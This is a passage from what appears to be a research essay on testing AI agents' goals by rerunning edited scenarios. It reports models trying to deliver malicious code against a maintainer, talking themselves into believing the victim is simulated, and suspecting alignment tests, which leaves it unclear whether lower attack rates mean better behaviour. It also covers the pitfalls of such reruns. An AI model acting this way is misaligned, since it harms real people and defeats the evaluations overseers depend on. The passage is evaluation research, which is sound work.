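In the theories of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff, an agent's beliefs determine when it may drop a goal. In these runs, the goal may have influenced the beliefs. As the attack went on, the model more often replied that the maintainer was simulated, although in 18 of 25 runs a second model judged that the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches conclusions that allow it to complete its task. If they are right, correcting a belief may not change the goal, because the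 model can find another reason to believe the same thing.

Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between replies and behaviour, but its size depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three showed a clear gap.

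### What can distort a rerun

An edit can change more than its author intends. Deleting the delivery robot's earlier plan also shortens its context and removes a mention of the parcel. As a check, one could delete a different sentence about the parcel and see whether the robot recharges more often. CHIVE uses model judges to discard experiments that alter several things at once and behaviours that shift for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine being renamed from Sarah to Anna after a slight rewording.

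Changing one condition at a time can miss the answer, because an agent may switch to some goals only when several conditions change together. If we reran the cleaning robot three times, correcting only its battery, then only its cargo, then only its mop, it would still not mop, and we might conclude that none of them mattered. We would have to try combinations. Three conditions allow eight combinations, but ten allow 1,024, so a tester needs some idea of which conditions to change together.

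Testing many edits also produces false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues used 10 runs of each version for their training data. With that many runs, an edit that has no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time would still appear to shift its rate by 50 percentage points or more in about 4% of tests. With 30 runs of each version, this would happen less than once in 5,000 tests.

Models that suspect they are being tested pose a harder problem, because more runs don't solve it. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. However, the later Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The improvement could therefore reflect better behaviour, better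 detection of tests, or both.

Suspicion can also raise the attack rate, because a model that thinks nothing is real may see no harm in attacking. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it said the results it was getting were fabricated. The researchers therefore left it out of their main analysis of the replayed incident.

A low rate may also depend on a condition that stayed the same in every run. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 scenarios, but the main reason it gave for not going through with an attack was practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of the task. It might behave differently if an attack were easier. Similarly, every version of the summary in the replay of the incident listed the attack among the model's next steps, even the versions that described the maintainer as real. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that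 a written plan like this can by itself keep a model pursuing a goal. Rerunning the incident without the plan would show whether it did so here.
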